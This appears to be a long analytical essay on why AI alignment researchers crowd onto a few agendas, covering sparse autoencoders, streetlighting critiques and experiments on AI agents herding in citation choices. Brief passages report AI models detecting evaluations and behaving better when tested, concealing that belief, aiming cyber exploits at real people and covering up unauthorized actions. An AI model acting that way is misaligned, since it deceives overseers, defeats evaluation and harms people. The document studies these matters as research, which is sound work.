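Which organisations have the most papers depends on how you count. If you credit each paper only to the organisation that led it, MATS comes first with 48, followed by the Canadian institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. If you credit a paper to every organisation that employs one of its authors, DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. Company researchers often mentor or join projects that other people lead, which raises their employers' totals in the second count. The first count also makes Mila look stronger relative to the companies than it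 should, because the team was stricter about crediting papers to companies than to other organisations.

Among charitable funders, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) is thanked in the most papers, with 120, compared with ten for the Long-Term Future Fund and eight for the Future of Life Institute. If its staff favour one agenda, there is no other charitable funder of similar size to back the others.

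Yet those 120 papers are only about 5% of the total, so one funder's taste can't directly explain the topics of the other 95%. The funder may still have more influence than its share of papers suggests. Money for a fellowship or a new research group often doesn't appear in the acknowledgements of the resulting papers, and a grantmaker's published list of interesting problems may attract people who never apply for a grant.

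### What companies study

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five AI companies with six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and used a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. They credited each institution on a joint paper in proportion to its share of the authors.

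The companies' safety work increasingly concentrates on aligning and testing models, mostly before release. Work on ethics and bias now comes mainly from universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risks in actual use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. Six company papers mentioned sycophancy, addiction, persuasion or similar effects on users' behaviour.

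From this point of view, alignment as a whole is the crowded topic, and Strauss and colleagues would probably regard a debate about interpretability versus agent foundations as a minor dispute within it. A keyword search misses papers that use other words, so 4% is probably too low. But the search found 8 papers on misinformation from companies and 53 from universities, and that gap would remain even if it had missed many papers.

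Companies' generative AI papers also get more citations, averaging 78 compared with 22 for the universities' papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind each have more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. These totals depend on a few very famous papers. The dataset accidentally omits the citations for one of them, OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions. Adding the 13,000 citations that Strauss and colleagues attribute to it would raise OpenAI's total for all generative AI research from about 17,700 to 30,700.

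Published papers are also an increasingly poor guide to what companies work on. Companies seem to have published fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest drop at DeepMind, which may be withholding research for competitive reasons. A company could be expanding its work on an agenda while publishing less about it.

### The rise of sparse autoencoders

Following a popular agenda from start to finish helps us judge whether it deserved its popularity, which paper counts can't show. Sparse autoencoders are the best candidate because two of the teams that promoted them have since explained publicly why their priorities changed.

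At any point in a language model's computation, its activity is a list of numbers, *x*. An SAE turns this into a much longer list, *f*, in which nearly all the entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild the original from it. Calling the rebuilt version *x̂*, a standard SAE learns by making this as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part of the formula is the error in rebuilding *x*. The second is a penalty for using many features at once, weighted by λ. The formula does not reward features for having a clear meaning or being useful.

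In October 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* reported that many features in a very small language model had clear meanings. This was real evidence, and it fitted the theory of superposition, which much of the field then accepted. Over the next year, researchers showed that the paper's method also ran on the largest models.

DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Smith and colleagues now think they made serious tactical mistakes. They had mostly measured progress by how accurately an SAE could rebuild a model's activity with a given number of features. New designs kept improving this score, but nobody knew what a better score meant. A perfect SAE would have been very useful, but they couldn't tell how close to perfect an SAE needed to be. They feel that in the first six months after Anthropic's paper they learned little about whether SAEs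 could do what they had hoped.

Nobody seems to have counted SAE papers by year, so we can't say exactly how steep the surge was. The best single figure comes from Arb Research, which lists 44 outputs under sparse coding, its heading for this work. Only red-teaming has more among the agendas it lists. Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes "enormous hype" around interpretability that tries to reverse-engineer networks, and growth from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

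### The tests and the change of direction

In March 2025 the DeepMind team published negative results and announced that it was giving SAEs lower priority. One test used probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect something, such as a harmful request. The team had predicted that a probe built from a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar kinds of data because its features would have clear meanings, but it generally didn't. SAEs also did poorly at removing unwanted knowledge from models. They remained useful for discovering things that researchers hadn't thought to look for.

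Other researchers were finding problems with SAEs at about the same time. Among the critiques that Arb Research lists, one reports that SAEs can find interpretable features even in a network with random weights, which hasn't learned anything. Another reports that two SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. If these results hold, a feature that makes sense to a human isn't necessarily one the network uses.

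In December 2025 the DeepMind team set out its "pragmatic" programme, which asks researchers to start from a problem that matters for safety, find a task that measures progress on it, and use the simplest method that works. The main example came from Anthropic, whose usual tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, partly because the model had become good at detecting that it was being tested. When Lindsey's team found the direction in the model's activity that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%.

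In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week, Nanda says this Anthropic result influenced his team's new approach. The influence came from a research finding, and anyone who reads it can judge whether it justifies the change.

Smith and colleagues call on other researchers to join them, though they don't say that reverse-engineering is useless or should stop, and they can't rule out that it would succeed with more time. Arb Research's 2025 review lists only three outputs under pragmatic interpretability. If the 2026 edition lists thirty, it will be hard to tell how many of the researchers behind them were persuaded by the argument rather than the team's reputation.

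Anthropic's own shift took longer to become public. In the December 2026 announcement, Lindsey explains that the team had been changing its priorities over the previous year. Day-to-day safety work increasingly needed interpretability. Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported something similar about GPT-6 Astra. Claude and other AI systems had also aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and tried to cover up unauthorized actions.

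### Fad or failed experiment?

The fall in interest doesn't look like the end of a fad, because it had plenty of evidence behind it. DeepMind's team made a prediction, tested it, reported that it was wrong and moved people to other work. The wider crowd was testing too. Going by their titles alone, at least eight of the 44 outputs on Arb Research's list evaluate SAEs, compare them with a rival or report a flaw. One of them is simply called *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*

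Researchers haven't dropped SAEs either. In June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson published a post on a new kind of SAE in *Circuits Updates*, the same series as Ayonrinde and Lindsey's note, and described SAEs as having become a valuable tool. Late in 2025, eight months after DeepMind's negative results, Arb Research estimated that 50 to 100 people were still working on SAEs. If most of them had only been copying DeepMind, you would expect more to have left by then, although people tend to finish papers they have started.

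The rise fits the idea of a fad better. There was good reason to try SAEs in 2023, but less reason for so many people to spend more than a year improving a score that nobody could connect to a practical benefit. The tests that eventually changed minds didn't depend on a new invention. A team could have compared a probe trained on SAE features with an ordinary probe much earlier. DeepMind's researchers say they would have made faster progress if they had worked that way.

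One commenter on the DeepMind post goes further and blames a "genius worship culture" around one of the field's founders, which would be herding in the strict sense. The commenter considers the outcome "entirely foreseeable", and had left interpretability out of an earlier list of unsolved safety problems because they doubted it would work. This shows that doubt was possible at the time, but not that everyone who disagreed was deferring to somebody. Some had seen the same features, found them convincing and made an honest mistake.

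If Cammarata is right that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, SAEs were built to solve a problem that ordinary improvements in network design mostly remove. The field would then have been wrong about both why it needed SAEs and how useful they were. But Cammarata also thinks the prospects for understanding networks are much better than people feared, which would be a reason not to give up on understanding them.

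Interpretability researchers seem to have learned to test earlier. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that keeps the basic idea of an SAE but replaces the list of features with ordinary text. One language model describes a target model's internal activity in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activity from the description. As with an SAE, training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward true explanations.

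This time the first paper included practical tests. The researchers used the tool while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and it revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They checked these findings with other methods. AI agents given the tool were also better at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model than agents using the alternatives. Early results like these can still mislead, but they give other teams a reason to adopt the tool besides Anthropic's use of it.

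## Is popularity the cause of the crowding?

Some of the sharpest critics of alignment's choice of topics think people end up on certain problems because those problems are easier to make progress on or easier to explain to funders, and don't mainly blame votes or famous names. If they're right, researchers could crowd into the same problems even if nobody saw what anyone else had chosen.

### Why easy problems keep their researchers

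In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth compares most AI safety researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Wentworth, who prefers theoretical work in the style of physics, thinks most of the field studies easy problems and neglects the ones likely to decide whether humanity survives.

He explains this with two imaginary newcomers who each get a few months to try something. Alice picks eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't trust the sensors they would use to check. Bob picks debate. Alice learns why ELK is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying. People can easily see that Bob is making progress on something,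 even though it is very hard to measure whether his work makes anyone safer.

An agenda can become crowded without anyone copying anyone else. Suppose 100 newcomers a year start on an easy agenda and 100 on a hard one, and that 80% of the people on the easy agenda stay each year, compared with 40% on the hard one. The easy agenda settles at 100 / (1 − 0.8) = 500 people and the hard one at 100 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 167. Three quarters of the field then work on the easy agenda, although newcomers had no preference for it.

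When Alice leaves, what she learned also tends to stay hidden. If she doesn't write up her failure, the next newcomer can't tell whether twenty people have already got stuck on ELK or nobody has tried. Results go unreported well beyond alignment, too. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) describes a publication system that rewards new discoveries over confirmations, and lists unreported results as one consequence.

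Wentworth thinks companies select in a similar way. He imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to AGI but also needs a safety strategy. One adviser believes that alignment is incompatible with racing, while the other holds a view that could be stretched to justify racing. The executive adopts a version of the second view and presumably hires people whose research fits it.

Wentworth concedes that, under his selection model, the easy problems could be the right ones to work on. A critic who reviewed the post a year later thinks they often are, and that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation. Suppose solving a hard problem would do ten times as much good as solving an easy one, but a year's work has a 1% chance of solving the hard problem and a 20% chance of solving the easy one. A year spent on the easy problem would then do twice as much good on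 average. Wentworth thinks most easy work has almost no value, so for him a better chance of success doesn't make it worthwhile. They disagree about what the easy work is worth, and Wentworth leaves that argument to other posts.

Theorists also disagree about which problems are the hard ones, so someone who refuses to leave what they think is a hard problem may spend years on an irrelevant one. And in the discussion below his post, Wentworth largely exempted interpretability, the field's largest agenda, from his complaint. He considers most interpretability work poor, but he thinks the popular work isn't chosen too badly and might plausibly solve the core problems if it had about ten times as long.

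### Who enters the field

Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation, because he sees newcomers turn away from hard problems before anyone has had time to cut the newcomers' funding. Another imaginary researcher, Carol, realises that a tampered sensor could completely hide a failure. She briefly wonders how to do without the sensors, sees no way to begin and goes back to an easier question. She finds a justification afterwards. Wentworth says the most common one is that the people around her treat her easier work as useful, which would be a form of social influence.

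This is difficult to test because Wentworth thinks anyone argued out of one rationalisation will find another, so nothing a researcher says in their own defence can count against his view. One reader dismissed it as "armchair psychologizing". The best evidence he offers is a workshop in which people tried to solve whole levels of a puzzle game before playing them. Apparently they often assumed away the difficult part and said the puzzle was impossible otherwise.

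Wentworth blames the crowding on recruitment. He thinks the field has drawn most of its newcomers from university effective altruism clubs, whose members are fairly typical science students, when it needs people with roughly the ability and knowledge of a physics postdoc. The critical reviewer says he gets several checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of MATS fellows. A commenter from MATS put undergraduates at about 20% of recent fellows and ranked student groups only sixth among the sources of applicants. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues reported that 48% of the 63 fellows in the winter 2023–24 programme were still studying for a degree of some kind. MATS has also become much harder to get into. According to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, its acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025.

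These figures count against the claim about student clubs, but hardly against the story of Alice and Bob. Tougher entry could even favour Bob, if the people choosing fellows look for visible results. According to the same MATS source, the programme mostly trains "Iterators", people who are good at running experiments. The share of strong "Connectors", who link theory to experiments, seems to have fallen, though their number has probably grown along with the programme. Nobody seems to have tested the remedy by giving ELK to a group of physics postdocs and seeing whether they do any better.

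### Do average researchers decide what spreads?

Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, replied to Wentworth that in many fields most work is bad, but a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth agreed, but said the problem in alignment is that the bad work is what spreads.

He has a separate argument about why this happens in science generally. He thinks researchers of roughly median ability decide which ideas spread, because they greatly outnumber the best ones. If most people in a field don't understand statistics, papers with bad statistics will do well, even if the most competent people see the mistakes. His main example is the replication crisis, in which many published findings, notably in psychology, did not hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Critics had complained about the statistics for years, but most researchers had not changed their methods.

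In a field of 100 people choosing between two ideas, the ten best researchers might all prefer A, while the other 90 prefer B by 54 to 36. B would then win by 54 to 46. But if five of B's supporters recognised the ten as better judges and followed them, A would win by 51 to 49.

The argument depends on whether ordinary researchers can tell who is good. In engineering they often can, as one commenter pointed out, because the better engineer's machine works. Some alignment work is like this, such as building monitors, which either catch planted misbehaviour or miss it. Outsiders have a much harder time telling who is good at agent foundations.

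Other commenters doubted that the median researcher matters so much. Lab heads have far more influence than their junior staff, and some ordinary researchers understand the problem well. One commenter remembered a researcher admitting, before the crisis, that most work in their field was poorly supported but that this was how things were done. Teaching statistics to such people wouldn't help, since they already know about the problem and have no reason to act on it.

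Wentworth worries that people defer too little to the few who know better. This is nearly the opposite of the worry about cascades, where people defer too much and lose their own information. Both can happen in one field if people defer readily but pick the wrong leaders.

### Problems that leaders can see

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) argues that crowding onto legible problems can do harm even when the research succeeds. Dai defines a legible problem as one that company leaders and policymakers can understand, so they are unlikely to release an AI while the problem looks unsolved. They may release it with illegible problems unsolved because they don't see those problems. Solving the legible problems therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

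Suppose the legible problem will take five years to solve and the illegible one eight. Leaders release the AI in year five, when the illegible problem needs three more years of work. If extra researchers help solve the legible problem in three years, leaders release the AI then, with five years of work left on the illegible one. If someone instead made leaders understand the illegible problem, the leaders would wait until year eight. This is why Dai considers making a problem legible almost as good as solving it.

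Several commenters doubted that leaders would wait. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". If competition forces a release in year four regardless, the extra researchers do some good, because they solve one problem in time. Dai replied that the argument still holds for problems that would delay a release, such as models that help terrorists build bioweapons. That makes the argument easier to defend, but it then applies to less research, since much popular alignment research may not be holding up any release.

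Legible work can also be a necessary first step, because researchers may need to learn how to align today's models before they can align ones too capable for people to check. Dai attributes this reply to Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback. Wentworth, commenting on Dai's post, thinks progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse. His main example is training from human feedback, presumably because he worries that rewarding a model for pleasing people also teaches it to hide whatever would displease them.

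Another commenter thought the idea was already common. In a 2023 talk, Buck Shlegeris had described choosing technical work by asking how it could improve the plans of a company that was already doing its best. Someone who reasons this way deliberately looks for problems that companies have missed. The resulting work might still seem legible to a forum reader, so a measure of legibility depends on whose understanding is measured.

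The objection most relevant to crowding is that legible problems may simply be more important. If so, Dai's advice would move scarce researchers from urgent work to what one commenter called "fruitless navel-gazing". Dai left examples out of the post, reasoning that readers who couldn't see a problem would dismiss it, but later published a list. That worry is reasonable, but it makes the general claim hard to check, because a problem that almost nobody thinks important could be either illegible or unimportant.

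Both critics' posts were popular on the forum they were criticising. Dai's passed 200 karma and the moderators curated it. Wentworth's reached 328, which the hostile reviewer attributed to how provocative it was. Many readers will upvote a complaint that the field works on the wrong things, but upvoting it doesn't commit them to change what they work on.

### An idea with nothing to work on

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant worry that an AI's work is harder to check if the AI has learned what people want or approve of. The post ranked low in LessWrong's review of 2019, and one of the two tried to explain why it hadn't caught on.

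If an AI that knows nothing about people designs a city's transit system and the inspectors like it, the design is probably good. But an AI with a detailed model of the inspectors' judgement may have found a design that merely looks good to them, as a student who practises on past exams can pass without learning the subject. An AI that understands people well is also better equipped to manipulate them.

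Kumar and Garrabrant wanted more practical work on systems without such models, but admitted that it was unclear how to make one useful. In the comments on *2019 Review*, Garrabrant said that when he explains the danger, people usually ask what they should do instead, and he shrugs. He considered offering an unrealistic plan that involved turning Jupiter into a computer, so that there would at least be a plan. But he feared that everyone would discuss how unrealistic it was and ignore the question of what to do.

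The post had well-placed supporters. Kumar worked at DeepMind, and Garrabrant worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which pioneered alignment research. Their standing wasn't enough to attract many researchers when a newcomer who agreed with them would have had no obvious first project.

Ease isn't the only possible explanation. The researcher who disputed the arguments in the comments thought that an independent check on an AI mattered far less than designing it properly. Garrabrant decided during that exchange that the post had probably failed to convey his real reason. He thinks it is easier to tell thoughts about transistors from thoughts about people than to tell safe thoughts about people from dangerous ones. Readers may therefore have rejected a weaker argument than the one he had in mind.

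Language models trained on human text also became the leading AI systems. Kumar and Garrabrant had warned that such training made an AI more likely to develop a model of people. After that, avoiding human models meant working on something unlike the AI that companies were building and paying people to study.

### Testing the four explanations

Copying, shared evidence, ease and money all produce crowds, but they should produce them at different times and among different people.

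| Cause | When people join | After negative results | People from outside the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | after prominent researchers do, even without new results | they leave when the prominent researchers leave | few join, unless their own colleagues are joining |
| Shared evidence | after a convincing result, in many places at once | they leave if the results are strong, whoever published them | they join if they read the same papers |
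| Ease | after good tools, data or models become available | they stay while papers are still easy to write | many join, on topics close to their old ones |
| Money | after grants and jobs appear | they stay until the money runs out | they join where someone pays them |

The timing of interpretability's rise doesn't show clearly whether popularity caused it. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) called reverse-engineering networks probably the most broadly respected direction in the field, months before Anthropic published its paper on sparse autoencoders. Interpretability also became the largest safety topic at the big conferences that year, mostly with papers that people must have written before Anthropic's appeared. So the area was already crowded before that breakthrough. Copying could explain why the respect came first, but researchers already had striking results from image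 models, and these could have persuaded many of them separately.

Research on emergent misalignment spread quickly in 2025 after a surprising finding that other teams could reproduce on small models. Researchers may have taken up the topic because they saw the same convincing evidence, or because the experiment was easy to repeat. Both explanations predict rapid growth after the finding, so we can't distinguish them by timing in this case.

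The response to negative results on SAEs looks least like copying. DeepMind's well-known team moved on in March 2025, yet dozens of people were still working on SAEs eight months later, some running their own tests. This fits the explanation that researchers respond to shared evidence, since the results were mixed and SAEs remained useful for some purposes. It fits the explanation that researchers choose easy work about as well. A negative result even creates easy new papers, because anyone can test whether the same flaw appears in another model.

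Behavioural priming in psychology is a useful comparison. It is the claim that a subtle cue, such as a list of words about old age, changes how people act. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* suggests that sceptical scrutiny plausibly reduced the number of priming studies in major outlets. But the decline alone doesn't show why it happened. Journals could have become wary of priming while many psychologists still believed in it, or psychologists could have stopped studying it because respected colleagues had.

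Growth from outside the field is the best evidence against copying as the main cause of the crowding, at least at conferences. The four largest conference safety topics have 1,698 papers. About 600 safety papers on any topic have a known tie to alignment's own organisations, training programmes or funders. Even if all of those were on the four largest topics, and another tenth had ties that the conference team missed, more than 900 papers on those topics would come from other researchers. It is unlikely that most of these researchers chose their topic by watching karma or deferring to the alignment field's founders.

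They may still have copied each other, however. Machine learning has famous laboratories and fashionable topics, and a robustness researcher can follow those without reading LessWrong. The figures rule out only the simple explanation that a small, close-knit community persuaded itself to pursue a few agendas and so produced most of the papers on them.

The ease of moving into this work explains well why outsiders have joined it. Someone who already attacks image classifiers can use many of the same skills to attack language models, which are now easy to get. Shared evidence may also explain why outsiders joined, since AI systems have become capable enough to give more people a reason to worry.

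Money's effect on what researchers study is hard to judge from their papers. The largest charitable funder is acknowledged in only about 5% of safety papers, but acknowledgements don't list salaries. If a company hires thirty interpretability researchers, their papers will look the same whether they chose the topic for the pay or would have worked on it anyway.

### How the causes combine

Each of the four can enlarge the effect of another, so treating them as rivals can be misleading. In the earlier example of the easy and hard agendas, people stay three times as long on the easy one, and newcomers split evenly between the two. Suppose instead that only half of the newcomers split evenly, while the other half follow the crowd and divide in proportion to each agenda's current size.

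If *x* is the easy agenda's share of the field, the share of newcomers who join it is *e* = 0.25 + 0.5*x*. Because they stay three times as long, the field settles where

x = 3e / (1 + 2e),

which gives *x* = √0.75, or about 87%. The table compares this with the other cases.

| Newcomers who follow the crowd | Easy agenda's share if people stay equally long on both | Its share if they stay three times as long |
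|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| Half | 50% | 87% |
| All | whatever it was at the start | close to 100% |

In the middle row, copying alone doesn't cause crowding, because newcomers who choose independently keep pulling the field back to an even split. When one agenda is easier, its early results give it a lead, and copying enlarges that lead. Stopping all copying would reduce the easier agenda's share from 87% to 75%, while making the agendas equally easy would reduce it to 50%.

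The numbers are invented, and different ones could make copying matter more. If people stayed only slightly longer on the easy agenda, its lead without copying would be small, but that lead could grow to near-total dominance if almost everyone followed the crowd.

Popularity can also make an agenda easier to join, since a popular agenda has more mentors and shared code. People on the EA Forum have wondered why alignment gained so many new research groups but hardly any new agendas, and one suggestion was that newcomers find it easier to join an agenda than to invent one. A newcomer may truthfully say that they copied nobody and chose a topic for its good mentor and working software, but the mentor and software may be there because earlier researchers copied others.

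### How to separate them

An easy first step would be to use the existing conference data to compare, year by year, the topics of papers with and without ties to the field's own organisations. If outsiders moved into interpretability at the same time as insiders, a common cause such as new evidence or better tools would be more likely. If outsiders followed a year or two later, they might have been copying insiders or waiting for the tools.

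An experiment could give better evidence, and a large fellowship would be a good place to run it. The organisers could write up 60 possible projects and randomly give half of them a starter kit with working code, data and a small result to reproduce. Separately, they could randomly choose half of the 60 to come with a guaranteed year of funding. The kits and funding have to be assigned to projects rather than to applicants, because applicants would share the code and hear about the funding.

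The information shown to applicants could also vary. Half would see how many people applied to each agenda the year before. An independently chosen half would get a short summary of the best evidence for and against each agenda. The numbers would be real, so this wouldn't deceive anyone. If copying matters, applicants who see last year's numbers should crowd onto the popular agendas more than those who don't. If the summaries reduce this crowding, some of the copying probably happened because applicants lacked evidence.

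With 2,000 applicants, slightly fewer than MATS had for summer 2026, the experiment would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 36% in the share choosing the most popular agenda. But with only 30 projects in each group, it could reliably detect only a large effect of starter kits or funding, about 0.7 standard deviations in the number of people each project attracts. Several fellowships would have to pool their projects to detect a smaller effect reliably.

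The organisers should also ask each person privately what persuaded them and what result would make them give up the agenda. When there is a negative result, they could see who leaves. Someone who stays after the very result they said would make them leave probably had another reason for working on the agenda.

The follow-up would have to last at least two years, because Alice and Bob differed only in who stayed. Both applied, got funding and started work.

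## What happens when AI systems choose what to read and cite?

Researchers increasingly ask AI systems what to read. AI research agents, which carry out many steps of a project by themselves, often choose their own papers. AI readers could reduce crowding because they can read far more papers than a person can, but they could also worsen it because a few companies' models now advise many people.

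### How researchers use AI to find papers

The best available figures on researchers' use of AI come from publishers' surveys from 2025. In Elsevier's *How AI is transforming researchers' daily work*, 58% of researchers had used AI tools for work, up from 37% a year earlier. 61% use AI to find and summarise new studies, and 51% use it for literature reviews. These last two figures are presumably shares of the researchers who use AI, since 61% is more than 58%. If so, about 35% of all researchers use AI to find and summarise new studies.

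Springer Nature's *Researchers' Use of AI for Content Discovery and Submission Decisions* (2025) found lower use. When asked where they look for research, 23% of respondents named AI tools, 65% named specialist search engines such as Google Scholar, and 36% named colleagues' recommendations. AI use is probably higher now. Alignment researchers may well use AI more than most, but nobody seems to have surveyed them.

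Popularity can affect which papers an AI system suggests. A model that answers from memory is more likely to recall papers mentioned often in its training data. A model with a search tool may follow citation links, and heavily cited papers have more links leading to them. The system in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) follows these links after an initial keyword search. Some developers also deliberately make popularity a criterion for choosing papers. *SurveyAgent-HKA* (2026) describes a tool for writing literature surveys that picks papers partly by their citation counts and recent popularity.

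### How models' citations differ from people's

In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the citation sentences from 1,746 papers on language processing and asked six models to fill the gaps with real papers. They compared each model's choice with the human author's at the same point in the text. The models' choices generally had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the authors' choices. The gap was much smaller for citations that disagreed with a paper or competed with it, and in those cases two models chose less-cited papers than people did.

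This is better evidence of bias than a comparison with the typical paper. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that the real papers cited by ten models had median citation counts of 359 to 1,132, compared with 50 to 100 for their fields. But people also cite well-known papers more than typical ones, so much of that gap would remain even if the models cited exactly as people do.

The models in Liu and colleagues' test also relied less on personal connections. Human authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator 7 to 10% of the time, compared with less than 2% for the models. A model might therefore treat a newcomer with no connections in a field more fairly than established researchers do, provided it has information about the newcomer's paper.

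The models did worse at reproducing criticism. When the original sentence criticised or contrasted with earlier work, their replacements did so only 35 to 51% of the time. That could help a mistaken consensus last, since readers would see fewer objections to it.

### Agents that see what other agents chose

Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, adapted the Music Lab experiment for AI readers. The study used 1,000 agents, each a fresh run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent received, in random order, the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025, and listed as many as it liked to read in full.

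Half of the agents, in five communities of 100, saw nothing else. The other half, in another five communities, also saw how many earlier agents in their own community had chosen each paper.

| | Counts hidden | Counts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Papers chosen per agent | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| Papers that at least one agent chose | 90 | 73 |
| Average Gini coefficient | 0.753 | 0.844 |
| Papers that received 80% of a community's choices | 22.6 | 13.2 |
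| Share of choices that differed between two communities | 7.3% | 10.6% |

Each of the five communities that saw counts was more unequal than any of the five that didn't. The Gini coefficient would have been about 0.13 if the agents had picked papers at random, and about 0.85 (for lists of 17 papers) or 0.87 (for lists of 14) if every agent in a community had picked the same papers. So the agents agreed strongly even without counts, and seeing counts brought them close to the maximum.

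The overall ranking of the papers was nearly the same with and without counts, with a correlation of 0.953. Most of the narrowing came from agents dropping less popular papers, not from their choosing new favourites. But each ranking combines five communities, which hides some differences between them. Within a community that saw counts, a paper that was 10 percentage points ahead among the first ten agents was still about 3 points ahead among the other 90, after adjusting for its general appeal. Without counts, almost none of that early lead lasted.

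A second experiment tested the effect of early luck. Chupilkin took 20 papers of middling popularity and set up 20 new communities of ten agents each. In each community, ten of these papers, chosen at random, started with five selections, and all other papers started with none. Agents chose the papers with a head start 60% of the time, compared with 14% for the same papers without one. The gap was as large among the last five agents as among the first five, so the agents showed no sign of correcting it.

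The size of this effect should be interpreted cautiously. The first agent in a community saw ten papers with five selections each and 104 with none. It could reasonably have concluded that five earlier agents had all picked the same ten papers, which is a much stronger endorsement than a few scattered votes. Some of the gap may also have arisen because the boosted papers drew choices away from the others, making the 14% figure lower than it would have been without any boosting.

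The experiment also used only one model, on a low reasoning setting. Agents saw only abstracts and never had to read the papers they listed, so they lost nothing by adding one. In the original Music Lab, popularity seemed to affect people's choice of songs to try more than their opinions after listening. Chupilkin's agents only chose papers, so the experiment can't show whether an AI reader would reject a popular but weak paper after reading it.

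### Different models with the same favourites

A researcher might try to avoid one model's habits by asking several. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this would help, using eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

The researchers collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. For each writing task, a model saw 30 of the papers, chosen at random, and could cite at most ten. The researchers kept the titles and abstracts but invented the authors, shuffled the dates and hid the journals and citation counts. Every paper had the same chance of appearing. This design meant the models couldn't favour a paper for its fame or search ranking unless they recognised it from the text.

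They then compared each model's choices with random picks from the same lists. With random picks, the 12 most-cited papers would get 15.6% of the citations, which is more than a tenth because some papers always get picked more often by chance. The models gave their top 12 between 23% and 30%. Each model also left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, although each paper had appeared about 30 times.

The models largely agreed on which papers to favour. For each model, the researchers measured how much more or less often it cited each paper than if it had picked at random. The average correlation between pairs of models on this measure was 0.65, or 0.71 after a correction for noise. Models from different companies agreed almost as much as models from the same company.

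A standard formula shows how little variety this leaves. If *n* models have preferences that all correlate at *r*, averaging them cancels individual quirks only as well as averaging this many independent models would:

n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

Eleven models with a correlation of 0.65 are equivalent to about 1.5 independent models, and a hundred such models would still be equivalent to only about 1.5. Similarly, when Alemohammad and colleagues mixed the models' citations, an equal mix removed only 28% of the extra concentration, and the best mix they could find left more than half of it.

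The models seemed to prefer papers about core methods and theory to papers about applications. A general paper called *Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features* did especially well, while one on 3D object detection did badly. The researchers had models reword all the abstracts and found that the preferences of the model they retested barely changed. When the researchers paired the abstracts with different authors and dates, the models still preferred the same abstracts. So the models were responding to the content of the abstracts, though they may have learned which kinds of content to favour from citation patterns in their training data.

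These shared favourites could be the better papers. To test this, the researchers gave 53 of the same tasks to eight experts, whose choices looked almost random. The experts' top 12 papers got 18.9% of the citations, compared with 18.7% for random picks. But one expert did 41 of the 53 tasks, so this is mostly a comparison between eleven models and one person. The comparison makes it less likely that the models' favourites were obvious to any competent reader, but it doesn't show that the models were wrong, because near-random choices aren't necessarily better.

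The limit of ten citations also mattered. In early trials without it, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices looked no different from random ones. A shared preference therefore matters most when space or reading time is short, such as when a researcher asks which five papers to read first.

### What hiding the counts would change

AI readers can choose the same papers for two separate reasons. They may have the same preferences, and so make the same choices without seeing one another's. They may also herd, which means they respond to popularity counts, so a paper's early lead grows.

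In Chupilkin's results, shared preferences and visible counts both increased inequality. With the counts hidden, shared preferences raised the Gini coefficient from the 0.13 expected by chance to 0.753. Showing the counts raised it to 0.844. Hiding them would remove only the second increase, because the agents would still prefer the same papers.

The counts still matter because they can lift a paper that happened to start well, whereas shared preferences favour the same papers every time. In the second experiment, the counts moved middling papers from rarely chosen to usually chosen, and a merely lucky paper could come to be chosen more often in the same way. Hiding the counts should therefore reduce the role of luck much more than it reduces inequality.

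Hiding current citation counts also can't remove the effect of a paper's popularity on a model's training. If people write about a paper often, later models will train on more text about it and may recommend it more, even if they are never given its citation count. Alemohammad and colleagues could not tell how much of the shared preference began this way.

### Evidence that AI broadens reading

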